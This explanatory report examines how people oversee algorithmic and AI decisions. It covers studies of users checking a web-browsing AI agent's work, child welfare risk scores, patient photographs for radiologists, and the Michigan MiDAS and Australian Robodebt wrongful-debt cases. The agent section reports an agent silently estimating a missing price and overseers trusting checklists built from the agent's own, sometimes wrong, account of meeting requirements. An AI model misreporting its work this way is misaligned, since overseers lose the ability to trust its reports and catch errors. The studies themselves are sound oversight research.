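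Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, but the group that answered both was not significantly more accurate than the group with no prompt. The researchers also interviewed 12 other people while they did some of the tasks. Both questions often led these people to return to the original documents, which some had barely looked at before. A similar question on a benefits screen, such as "What does this flag assume about the claimant's income?", would probably help only if officials had the relevant documents and enough time to read them.

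### Checking the work of an AI agent

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as visiting one website after another to compare prices, so an overseer has to check a long record of actions as well as the final answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people do this with Magentic-UI, a system that controls a web browser and shows the user a written record and screenshots of each step.

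In the first of three small studies, 12 people used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases, the agent failed to find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed. An error like this is easy to miss because every other step may be correct.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People recognised only 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, and 65% with a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The researchers used different tasks for each summary, which may explain some of the gap. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, but a sensible plan doesn't guarantee that the agent carried it out correctly.

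For the final study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this display and four with the standard record. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Standard record | New display |
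|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| All judgments correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows were calculated from the percentages and average scores in the paper. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two more right answers. They caught as many errors as before, though each one took them about 40 seconds less to catch. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 participants, the study can't rule out a real improvement or decline in accuracy, but it gives no sign that the new display helped people catch more errors.

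The ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers added them by hand but relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a green tick. A checklist that repeats an AI's account of its own work helps overseers read that account faster, but gives them no independent reason to doubt it. Participants could search the web, and some redid the task, which may have made the difference between the two displays look smaller than it would be in everyday use.

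The same could happen with a summary of a benefit claim. If a fraud tool had misread a claimant's bank statement, a red cross beside "declared all income" would help the overseer find the mistake but might also make them more likely to believe it.

### When the score on the screen was wrong

Participants in these experiments had little at stake and mostly did unfamiliar tasks. Two child welfare studies show what trained staff do with a score in real cases.

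In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 they have used a tool that scores each family from 1 to 20 for the risk of future problems, such as the child's removal from home. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. For some time a technical fault gave the tool wrong information, including zeros for families that had a relevant history, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

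De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions up to the end of 2017. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases the tool labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were therefore more willing to overrule the tool when it was wrong, even though overruling it meant asking a supervisor.

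Call workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. After investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. This suggests that the call workers had recognised real need and had not agreed with the corrected score just by chance.

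Scores that were too high had less effect on their decisions, except at the top of the scale. This matters for wrongly flagged benefit claimants, who are in the same position as the families with inflated scores. More than half of those families faced an investigation even though the tool's label was wrong. What the caller said may have justified some of these investigations, since the corrected score is a better estimate of risk but does not show what was happening in the home.

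The study examined past staff decisions, so it could not isolate what helped the staff. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several likely reasons. Workers heard the allegation directly from the caller and could look up the family's full records, which still contained the correct information when the score did not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records themselves. People hired later, who had always worked with a score, might not have done as well.

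The tool gave no explanation for its scores. If it had shown the data behind them, a worker might have spotted a zero that contradicted the family's file and reported the fault. But workers might equally have trusted the summary and stopped opening the file. Any display of evidence carries this risk unless it links to the original record.

### Information that the score leaves out

A randomised trial in Colorado provides stronger evidence that a score can help staff who have their own sources of information. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) followed 4,681 children reported to one county's child protection service between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within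 two years.

Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. A combined measure of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations, but this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen in advance which types of hospital visit to include, but not how to combine them.

The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. They calculated this rather than testing it, because a trial in which an algorithm alone decided which children to protect would have been illegal and impractical.

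The algorithm based its score on the family's history with child protection and other services and did not use the new allegation. A team member read the full allegation aloud before anyone looked at the score. The team could then ask whether the history made the new report more worrying, or whether the family's circumstances had changed. Meeting notes suggest that access to the score led teams to talk more about such changes and about who was living in the home, perhaps because they spent less effort piecing together the history.

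The workers also knew what the score left out. Their training before the trial used examples in which following the score would be a mistake. A child with no history might have a low score, but the law required an investigation if there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse. A child with a long history might have a high score, but the team should not investigate if the new report did not describe abuse or neglect as the law defines them. Like lessons about failure patterns, these examples are more useful than a general warning that the score can be wrong, because workers learn which fact to check in a particular case and what to do when they find it.

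The trial compared having the score with not having it, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the training, the group discussion or the order in which teams heard the information. It also did not measure how often teams corrected a wrong score. But together with the Allegheny study, it suggests that staff could disagree with an algorithm sensibly because they had a caller's account or a family record to compare with the score. The people who recognised the melanoma and then changed their minds had only the same photograph as the AI and a short list of warning signs, so they had little basis for keeping their answer when the AI disagreed.

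A benefits official would be in a similar position to those participants if the screen showed only the flag and the data behind it. A recent payslip or a phone call to the claimant could give the official a reason to overrule the tool, provided the official knows the tool did not take it into account.

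## Does showing affected people as individuals change decisions?

A payslip or a phone call gives an official new facts about a claimant, while a photograph or a few lines about the claimant's life might help by reminding the official that a mistake would hurt somebody. The closest tests come from radiology, where doctors read scans of patients they may never meet. Photographs helped radiologists notice when a scan belonged to the wrong patient, but there is only weak evidence that photographs make radiologists more careful in general. Charts that draw people as human figures have had little or no effect on viewers.

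### The moral buffer

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves psychologically from harm they help to cause. They don't see the person affected, and they may come to feel that the computer made the decision.

One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a tool that hospitals use to judge when further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. Its designers recommended it only for consultation. Cummings worried that overworked staff would start following it by default and tell themselves that the computer had turned off the life support. Another example is a military planning tool whose help feature is a cheerful dog. She thought the dog could make planning people's deaths feel less serious.

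Cummings's main evidence about distance is Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused to continue when they could see the person, compared with 35% when the person was out of sight and contact. She did not test any interfaces, and a photograph in a file is a much weaker reminder of a person than having them in the same room.

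She also cites a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer mistakes caused by over-reliance on automation, even though they weren't shown anyone's face. A benefits agency might likewise get more careful decisions by asking officials to explain each refusal, without showing them anything more about the claimant.

People affected by algorithmic decisions have a related complaint. Binns and colleagues (2018) asked people how just they found hypothetical examples, and the paper's title quotes one objection: "It's reducing a human being to a percentage". Someone could object to even a correct decision on these grounds. Adding a photograph to the official's screen would not address this objection, because the claimant would still receive the same letter.

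### Photographs beside CT scans

Yehonatan Turner, a trainee radiologist in Jerusalem, noticed that he approached ultrasound examinations, where he met the patient, differently from CT scans, where he didn't. For *The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination*, Turner and Hadas-Halpern (2008) added photographs to the files of 267 CT patients. All 15 radiologists who read the scans said they felt more empathy.

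Three months later, the same radiologists reread 30 of the scans without the photographs. All 30 contained incidental findings, which are abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan. The radiologists did not report them the second time in 80% of cases.

The 80% figure probably exaggerates the effect. If the researchers picked scans whose findings a radiologist had already reported, the second reading could only repeat those findings or omit some. Radiologists don't always mention the same minor abnormalities twice, so some would have been left out of the second report even with the photographs in place.

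AuntMinnie's *Pictures add a lot of words to radiologists' reports* (2008) reports a fairer comparison from the same project. Turner randomly assigned 96 scans to three groups. Radiologists read 32 with a photograph first and without one three months later, 38 in the opposite order, and 26 without a photograph both times. They noted an average of 4.01 incidental findings with the photograph and 2.74 without it, which is still a large drop of about a third.

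Radiologists' reports were longer with a photograph, whether the reading with the photograph came first or second, so practice cannot explain the difference. The group that never had photographs showed no consistent change (Ma, 2008, *Patient photos personalize imaging exams, affect radiologists’ approach to reading*).

The results come from a conference talk. The abstract describes 30 repeated scans, while RSNA's press release for the conference, *Patient Photos Spur Radiologist Empathy and Eye for Detail* (2008), describes 81. The Daily Herald reported soon afterwards that Turner had not yet submitted the study for publication.

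It is also unclear whether the radiologists became more accurate. Turner scored the reports on their length, the number of incidental findings, and whether they included a summary and further recommendations. Diagnostic Imaging's *Will patient pics improve or harm interpretation quality* points out that many incidental findings are harmless, and that proving this can expose patients to more radiation, a biopsy and needless anxiety. An official who saw a claimant's face might similarly ask for more documents without getting better at telling who was honest.

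A much larger study, *Patient Photograph Association With Radiologist Recommendations for Additional Imaging* (Guenette et al., 2024), examined 60,543 reports on head and neck scans. The odds that a radiologist recommended more imaging were 15% lower if the patient's record displayed a photograph, which amounts to about one fewer recommendation in every 100 reports. Only 18% of the reports were for patients with a photograph, and those patients may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

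The researchers did not know whether fewer recommendations were good or bad for patients. They suggest in Radiology Business' *Does placing a patient’s photograph in the EHR influence radiologist behavior?* that a photograph may make the decision "more subject to personal feelings". If so, a photograph could make one official more thorough and another more willing to overlook something.

### Catching the wrong patient

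Hospitals sometimes file an X-ray under the wrong patient's name. Radiologists often compare a new X-ray with an earlier one, and a photograph taken with each can help them check that both show the same person. In *A multiobserver study of the effects of including point-of-care patient photographs*, 90 radiologists each read ten pairs of chest X-rays. The researchers made some pairs from X-rays of different people and randomly chose which radiologists would see photographs.

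Radiologists caught 9 of 29 patient mix-ups (31%) without photographs of the patients and 23 of 30 (77%) with them, taking about a minute per pair of radiographs either way. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* (Tridandapani, Bhatti and colleagues, 2019) reports two other experiments in which the detection rate rose with photographs, from 12.5% to 64% in one and from 0% to 94.4% in the other.

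These experiments are much stronger evidence than Turner's study, because the researchers knew which pairs were wrong and published the results in journals. But sympathy probably had little to do with the improvement, since the radiologists could see that the two photographs showed different people. The photographs supplied facts missing from the main evidence, as did the callers' accounts that helped child welfare workers overrule a wrong score.

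Tridandapani and colleagues then used the system at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. In one case, a trainee noticed that a white woman's X-ray from six days earlier was filed with a Black woman's new one. The radiologist who read the earlier X-ray had not looked at the photograph and had missed the mistake. A technologist recognised the floor of the room in the photograph and took it to that part of the hospital, where a nurse identified the patient.

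Staff found only two mix-ups in roughly the first 8,000 X-rays. About one pair in 15 was mismatched in the experiment with 90 radiologists, whereas another large hospital had found 67 mix-ups in 1.7 million examinations. People may stop comparing faces when almost every pair matches. Tridandapani and two co-authors also had a commercial interest through their affiliation with a camera company, Camerad Technologies.

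Photographs can also draw attention away from the scan. In *Impact of patient photos on visual search during radiograph interpretation*, Krupinski, Applegate and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten radiologists checking the position of tubes on chest X-rays. With a photograph present, the radiologists looked at the X-ray fewer times and for less time overall. This may not have done any harm, since *Lessons Learned in Change Management in Deploying Novel Informatics Solutions* cites a preliminary study suggesting that photographs made radiologists more accurate at checking tubes and lines.

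A claimant's photograph cannot show whether they declared all their income. But a fraud tool might flag a claimant because it has attached another person's earnings to their file. Showing the date of birth and address from both records would help an official catch that mistake, much as comparing two patient photographs helps a radiologist catch a mix-up between patients.

### Human figures in charts

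A manager who reads yearly totals may never open a claimant's file. Designers have tried to humanize such totals with anthropographics, charts that represent people as human figures instead of bars. Built In's *Human-Looking Data Visualizations Don’t Boost Empathy — Yet* describes seven experiments that Jeremy Boy and colleagues ran in 2017 with data on human rights, in which the figures did not make viewers more empathetic.

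In *Can Anthropographics Promote Prosociality?*, Morais, Jansen and colleagues (2021) combined several design techniques and recruited large samples to improve the chance of detecting an effect. In two experiments, they compared a detailed chart of human figures with a simple bar chart and asked participants how they would allocate imaginary money. The human figures had a small effect at best. The researchers thought an effect this small might matter to a large donation campaign but would be very difficult to study further.

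Real stories and photographs contain more information than an icon does. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* showed people videos about a humanitarian crisis and let them donate money. Videos with stories and photographs of individuals raised the most, videos with only data raised less, and videos that mixed stories with data raised the least. This resembles the original experiment with Rokia, whose main result later failed to replicate. The paper also tested only one way of combining stories with data.

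Even if the result holds, it would not justify removing the data from a report to a manager. Someone who reads one claimant's story without any figures can't tell whether the tool has wronged one person or a thousand.

Chauvergne, Hachet and colleagues built a virtual reality display that connects statistics to individual people (*From Statistics to Individuals*, 2026). In one version, the user starts with a bar chart of women killed in suspected femicides in France. Zooming in turns the bars into squares, one for each woman, and then into life-sized figures with details of each death.

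Another version, about bicycle accidents, suggests a more practical use for overseers. The record of one fatal accident mentioned daylight and heavy rain. A view of the location showed that the cyclist had died in a car park, which the data did not include. A manager who opened a few of the 99 wrongly flagged claimants' files might likewise find a cause of the errors that the total does not show. The researchers studied how users reacted to the display, not whether it improved anyone's decisions.

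### Privacy, bias and fatigue

US health privacy law treats a photograph of a patient's face as an identifier, like a name or a medical record number. Turner's patients agreed to be photographed for the study, but Emory relied on its general consent form for treatment. Asking benefit claimants for consent would be awkward, because people who need the money may not feel free to refuse. Chauvergne and colleagues write that keeping victims anonymous protects their privacy but also dehumanises them.

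A face also gives an official irrelevant reasons to favour or distrust someone. Guenette and colleagues note that patients' appearance can bias medical staff. They found no clear sign that a photograph's effect depended on the patient's race, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference. Officials might feel more sympathy for claimants who are attractive or resemble them. The smaller offers to children with Russian names suggest that names carry a similar risk.

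The effect of a photograph may also fade. Fewer than a quarter of the CT scans at Turner's hospital that month came from patients in the study, so a file with a face may have received extra attention because it was unusual. An official who saw a face on each of several hundred files might stop noticing them or find the constant reminders exhausting, but none of these experiments tested that.

### One person's story in an AI-written summary

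Language models can now write the summaries that managers read, so the software may determine whether a report describes one claimant or gives the error rate. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tests how well such models spot biased writing and includes a rule for telling when a single story is misleading. Two trained annotators marked passages in 50 news articles that could trigger any of nine cognitive biases, including the identifiable victim effect.

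Under their rules, a named victim's story counts as a trigger if the writer uses it to support a claim and leaves out or plays down the wider figures, but not if the story is told alongside statistics. Here is how the rule might apply to summaries of the benefits example, with an invented claimant.

| Summary | Likely to count as a trigger? |
|---|---|
| "Amira, a cleaner with two children, missed her rent because the tool wrongly flagged her. The agency should stop using it." | Yes |
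| "The tool wrongly flagged 99 of 9,900 honest claimants, and officials refused payment to nine of them." | No |
| "The tool wrongly flagged 99 of 9,900 honest claimants. Officials refused payment to nine of them, including Amira, who missed her rent." | No |

The annotators judged the text but did not measure its effect on readers. The rules are also based on the assumption that a named victim produces a far stronger emotional response than statistics do, but the failed replications make this doubtful. The first summary would still be a poor basis for a decision even if it had no emotional effect on the manager, because it omits the number of other people the tool wrongly flagged.

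Fettach and De Bie tested how well six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, could find passages that could trigger the identifiable victim effect. Even after seeing ten annotated articles, the models averaged 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score is imprecise because only seven of the 50 articles contained such a passage. The models received one-line definitions instead of the full rules and did not use a reasoning mode, so they might do better with more help. For now, an agency would do better to require a count and a denominator in every summary than to ask a model whether a story is misleading.

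That requirement would not control which story appears. The model could put the same figures beside Amira's missed rent or beside a fraudster whom the tool had cleared, and the two versions might push a manager toward opposite decisions. An agency could have the software pick one of the tool's 109 errors at random, but about nine times out of ten it would pick an honest claimant's case. Showing one error of each kind would give the manager both sides, but the two kinds would look equally common unless the counts of 99 and 10 appeared beside them.

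## Why do wrongful outcomes go missing from the figures?

An agency can report how many honest claimants a tool wrongly flagged only if it knows who was honest. The benefits example assumes this knowledge, but a real agency has to acquire it case by case. Somebody must discover the mistake, contest it, persuade an official or a judge to confirm it, and record it as the tool's error, and cases are lost at each of these steps.

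Suppose officials accept all 189 flags and refuse payment to all 99 honest claimants. Sixty of them realise what the agency has accused them of, 20 appeal before the deadline and 14 win. The agency records ten of those wins as mistakes by the tool. It then reports that 10 of the 189 flags (5.3%) were wrong, when 99 (52.4%) were. The other 89 honest claimants probably appear in its records as fraud that the tool caught.

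An investigator could still find out the truth about most of those 89, because payslips and bank statements show what a claimant earned. But some decisions prevent the evidence from existing. An employer who rejects an applicant on a tool's advice never sees how well that person would have done the job. The employer will notice the weak candidates the tool recommended, but not the good ones it screened out.

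### Accused by default

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find and punish fraud. MiDAS decided most cases without human involvement, so it often replaced officials rather than aiding their decisions, though staff took part in more than a third of the cases the agency later reviewed. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarised the claimants' allegations, which describe how hard it was to discover or contest a mistake.

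MiDAS spread a person's total income for a three-month quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. A worker might earn $1,300 a week for five weeks, lose her job and truthfully report no income for the other eight. MiDAS would count her $6,500 as $500 a week, so she would appear to have hidden $500 in every week she claimed benefits.

The system then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account with the agency. MiDAS was searching through six years of claims, so many people no longer used their accounts. If claimants did not reply within ten days, the system found them guilty of fraud by default. The agency could demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but some letters went to old addresses and others never went out.

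Patti Jo Cahoo says she learned of a 2014 fraud finding against her only in 2015, when she applied for benefits again and the agency refused. She later lost her home. According to the complaint, staff told people who had missed the deadline that they could no longer appeal, and the agency left more than 90% of calls about appeals unanswered. Some claimants simply paid $250 a month with no end date. The complaint also alleges that officials took some judges off fraud cases after the judges raised concerns about the findings. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) supports part of this account. It reports that the state auditor found poor notice had kept people from appealing in time.

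The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Anyone who judged MiDAS by the money it brought in would have counted each wrongful penalty as a success.

### An error rate of 7%, 70% or 93%

The first warning in official figures came from appeals. In February 2016 the state's Auditor General reported that judges had affirmed only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). That December, the agency finished reviewing 22,427 fraud cases that the computer had decided and overturned 93% of them.

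*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the agency's final results for all the fraud findings from those two years that nobody had appealed.

| Fraud findings that nobody appealed | Number | Share the agency reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
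| Total | 62,784 | About 70% |

Only another 4,955 cases had gone through appeal, out of a combined total of 67,739. If the agency had calculated its error rate by dividing successful appeals by all its fraud findings, the rate could not have exceeded 7.3%, even if every appellant had won. The review reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed, or 65% of the combined total.

The 93% figure is right for the first cases the agency reviewed, but too high for the system as a whole. If those 22,427 cases are among the 40,195 in the table, the agency reversed about 75% of the rest. The rate might be lower for cases that went to an investigator because investigators caught some of the computer's mistakes, or because they received the stronger cases. Even the number of accusations was uncertain. Michigan Public reported 53,633 in December 2016, well below the total that emerged the next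 summer.

The 93% reversal rate also does not mean that 93% of the accused owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Treating an honest mistake as fraud and adding a penalty of four times the amount overpaid is still a wrongful outcome.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals of fraud findings in cases that had involved staff. In 72% of them, the original finding relied on averaging wages, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied wages for each week, and employers often did not. Such a reversal shows that the agency lacked evidence of fraud,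 but not what the person had earned. Only 13% of the reversals led to a refund, partly because many people had never paid the penalty, so a count of refunds would have missed most of the mistakes.

### Grant Bauserman's tax refund

Grant Bauserman claimed unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014, after leaving a job at the manufacturer Eaton Aeroquip. In December 2014 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused him of deliberately misleading it and told him he owed $19,910. He appealed online before the deadline, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void" and accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits. It then returned the money.

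Bauserman noticed the accusation and contested it on time, but still waited almost ten months for the agency to confirm its mistake. Teddy Broe, who joined Bauserman's lawsuit, missed his notices because they went to an online account he had stopped using, and the agency at first rejected his appeal as late. A third claimant, Karl Williams, lost his place in the case because he missed the deadline for notifying the state of his claim.

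The agency argued that the men could not seek damages because unemployment law gave them other remedies. In July 2022 four of the seven justices disagreed, holding that people can seek damages when the state violates their constitutional right to due process and no other adequate remedy exists. The state agreed to pay $20 million, and the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024. Two of the agency's supervisors won a separate federal case, the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), because the four remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures applied to them violated clearly established law.

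Michigan Public (2023) reports the agency's own estimate that computer errors led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people. The $20 million settlement covered only people from whom the state had taken money without a hearing, and a cut-off date excluded some of those. More than 3,000 people could share the money, according to Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*. A later researcher who measured the harm by counting compensated victims would therefore find fewer than one in ten of those wrongly accused.

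### When is a letter an error?

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015. The Department of Human Services compared tax records with the income people had reported to Centrelink, its benefits service. If the two differed, the department sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the figures. If the person supplied nothing more, the system calculated a debt from the tax data, often by averaging income as MiDAS did.

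Many people who received letters turned out to owe nothing. The department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, told the Senate in March 2017 that these letters were not errors because they were only requests for clarification (Crikey, 2017). The department's spokesman, Hank Jongen, also rejected the term "error rate" for such cases, according to The Mandarin's *Losing oxygen to leakers and the media, Centrelink's comms fall back*. Jongen and a minister had earlier described 20% of the letters as "issued in error", according to the blog Eigenmagic.

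The opposition MP Brian Mitchell published figures for July to December 2016 that the Senate had heard. The department sent 217,403 letters, of which 36,305 led to no debt. It raised 133,282 debts and later reduced or waived 12,733 of them. As with false alerts from facial recognition, the error rate depends on which outcomes are counted as errors and which total they are divided by.

| What counts as an error | Calculation | Error rate |
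|---|---|---|
| No letter, because a letter is only a question | 0 ÷ 217,403 letters | 0% |
| A debt the department later reduced or waived | 12,733 ÷ 133,282 debts | 9.6% |
| A letter that led to no debt | 36,305 ÷ 217,403 letters | 16.7% |
| A letter that led to no debt, leaving out unfinished cases | 36,305 ÷ 169,587 cases | 21.4% |
| A letter that led to no debt, or a debt later reduced or waived | 49,038 ÷ 169,587 cases | 28.9% |

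The department had a reasonable point, since a letter that someone answers with a payslip, and that leads to no debt, does less harm than a false debt. But the letter is still a false positive, and an agency needs to count it to know how often the system is wrong.

Calling the letter only a question also leaves out what happened to people who did not answer. Campbell told senators that the department had underestimated how many people would not respond. The Parliament of Australia's *Communicating with Centrelink*, a chapter of the Senate inquiry's report, includes her example from another part of the benefits system. The department had sent about 300,000 reminders, and 65,000 people who did not respond received a debt. It later cut about 21,000 of those debts to zero because the people had met the requirements but had not told the department. About a third of the debts were therefore wrong,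 and perhaps more, because others may have paid without checking.

The Senate committee concluded that some Robodebt recipients appeared to have done that. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare charity, estimated that more than 6,500 people first heard of their supposed debt from a debt collector because the letter had gone to an old address. If they paid, none of the rates in the table would count their debts as errors.

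The scheme ended after the Federal Court ruled it unlawful in late 2019. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly by averaging, according to APRA (2024), Australia's banking and insurance regulator. A debt the department had counted as correct in 2016 could therefore count as an error four years later, without anyone learning anything new about the person's income.

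### What officials knew and how they answered complaints

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) lists among the inquiry's findings "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis hidden. Holmes was also dismayed that the Ombudsman and the appeals tribunal did so little to stop the scheme.

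Holmes found that the minister Stuart Robert had defended the accuracy of the debts by "citing statistics which he knew could not be right". The minister Bill Shorten later read this passage to reporters. According to the MP Andrew Wilkie (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that two of the people Holmes had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) examined only particular events, including the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of the scheme.

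An individual complaint could reach a minister and still leave the official record unchanged. Rhys Cauzzo took his own life after the department pursued him for a miscalculated debt. Alan Tudge, then the minister responsible, ordered an investigation, but The New Daily (2023) reports that his adviser had already told officials its purpose was to let Tudge write that he was "confident the department has done everything correctly". In a letter, Tudge told Cauzzo's mother that the department had handled the case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively". The Royal Commission found that this claim was wrong and the letter misleading, according to AAP. It also criticised the department's executives for trying to control the narrative about the scheme instead of addressing concerns about its fairness and legality.

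The department did not confirm the error, even though there was a named victim and a grieving mother. This case shows that an agency with a reputation to protect can respond to an identified victim by defending itself, but a single case does not show how identifying a victim usually affects officials.

Testimony was more effective when people outside the department heard it. The department told the 2017 Senate inquiry that many people were "not engaged". One recipient, Michael, said his letter had arrived in his online inbox labelled "general", with nothing to suggest it was urgent. An advocacy group pointed out that the first version asked people to "confirm" their tax information. Some did so because the yearly total was correct, not realising that the system would then average it. The committee concluded that the department was responsible for the communication problem.

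These accounts changed the explanation for the department's figures, but the scheme continued for more than two years. The debts were already gone by the time the Royal Commission heard from 115 witnesses, so the evidence led instead to findings about individual officials and recommendations on how the benefits service should treat people.

### What would have revealed the errors sooner?

Agencies could look for errors themselves instead of waiting for appeals, and could record and publish what they find in more useful ways. The table shows what four such measures might have revealed in Michigan and Australia.

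| Measure | Michigan | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits of cases that nobody contested | Most of the computer's fraud findings did not stand up | Some people were paying debts they did not owe |
| A log of overturned decisions | Judges were affirming only 8% of fraud findings | Which debts the tribunal had set aside, and why |
| A public register of AI incidents | Little, until the press reported the problem | Another government had run into trouble with averaging |
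| Published results for each test case | The system wrongly accused people with uneven earnings | The same |

Random audits have the best evidence behind them. In Michigan, the agency eventually checked every uncontested finding rather than a sample, and found about 44,000 errors that appeals had missed. A random sample of 100 of the computer's findings would have been enough to reveal the problem, since it would usually have given a reversal rate within about seven percentage points of 85%. The agency could have taken one in the first few months.

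An audit like this works only if the auditors look for new evidence. In 15% of the reversals in Michigan's interim report, the agency had contacted the claimant and learned something new. An auditor who had checked MiDAS against the same averaged wages would have confirmed its mistakes. To measure missed fraud as well, an agency would have to audit some claims the tool had cleared, which means investigating people nobody suspects.

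The evidence for logs of overturned decisions is weaker. Michigan's appeals gave an early warning, and the share of fraud findings that judges did not affirm, 92%, was close to the share of the computer's decisions that the agency later reversed. But judges also affirmed only 21% of the agency's decisions in cases without a fraud allegation, and the 92% included cases they had dismissed or sent back. A log would need to record why each decision failed, so that staff could tell a wrong accusation from a procedural problem.

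The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials bring significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior staff, and that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions. It also recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback to managers, and suggested a body to audit automated decisions. The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle. They are based on a diagnosis of what went wrong in Australia and don't show that the remedy works. A log that only senior staff could read would have been of limited use in the Robodebt case, given what the Commission found about their conduct. If frontline staff could read it too, they would know which kinds of decision keep failing when they handle the next case.

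The AI Incident Database, a public register, includes a press report about Michigan's 93% figure. The agency had stopped letting MiDAS decide cases alone more than a year before that report, so the entry came too late to help the people it describes. It could have helped Australians, who were receiving Robodebt letters the same month, but only if it had explained that MiDAS averaged wages and someone in the Australian government had read it and acted.

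Burnell and colleagues, in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Science, 2023), proposed that developers publish a system's result on each test case, not just its average score. Outsiders could then look for failure patterns that the developer had missed or chosen not to report. With MiDAS, they could have sorted the cases by how much each person's wages varied from week to week and seen that the false accusations were concentrated among people with irregular work. A benefits agency would have to remove identifying details first, which is difficult when a file contains a person's job, town and weekly earnings.

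Neither case tested this proposal, which depends on how the developer decides which answers are right. If the developer of MiDAS had treated the quarterly average as each person's true weekly income, the published results would have shown the false accusations as correct.

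## Should one identified wrong count for more than a statistical one?

Suppose officials in the benefits example accept all 189 flags. Amira, one of the 99 honest claimants they refuse, wins her appeal. An audit then shows that 98 other people lost their payments in the same way, but does not identify them. The agency must decide how much effort to spend on Amira and how much on the others.

A display that makes managers think mostly of Amira biases them only if she deserves no more weight than the rest. Small and colleagues, who ran the experiments with Rokia, call it "straightforwardly normative" for a utilitarian to value lives equally. But they say there is no correct amount to give to a person in need. In their view, donors who favour Rokia are only being inconsistent, not giving her too much or the other children too little.

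Managers could therefore become consistent by neglecting Amira too, much as donors halved their gifts to Rokia after learning about the effect. That would be a poor result in a benefits office, because the law sets what each claimant should receive, whereas donors can choose how much to give. The agency should instead give the other 98 the same concern it owes Amira.

### The case for equal weight

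Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015) write in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* that a preference for identified people leads societies to spend money reactively and put treatment before prevention.

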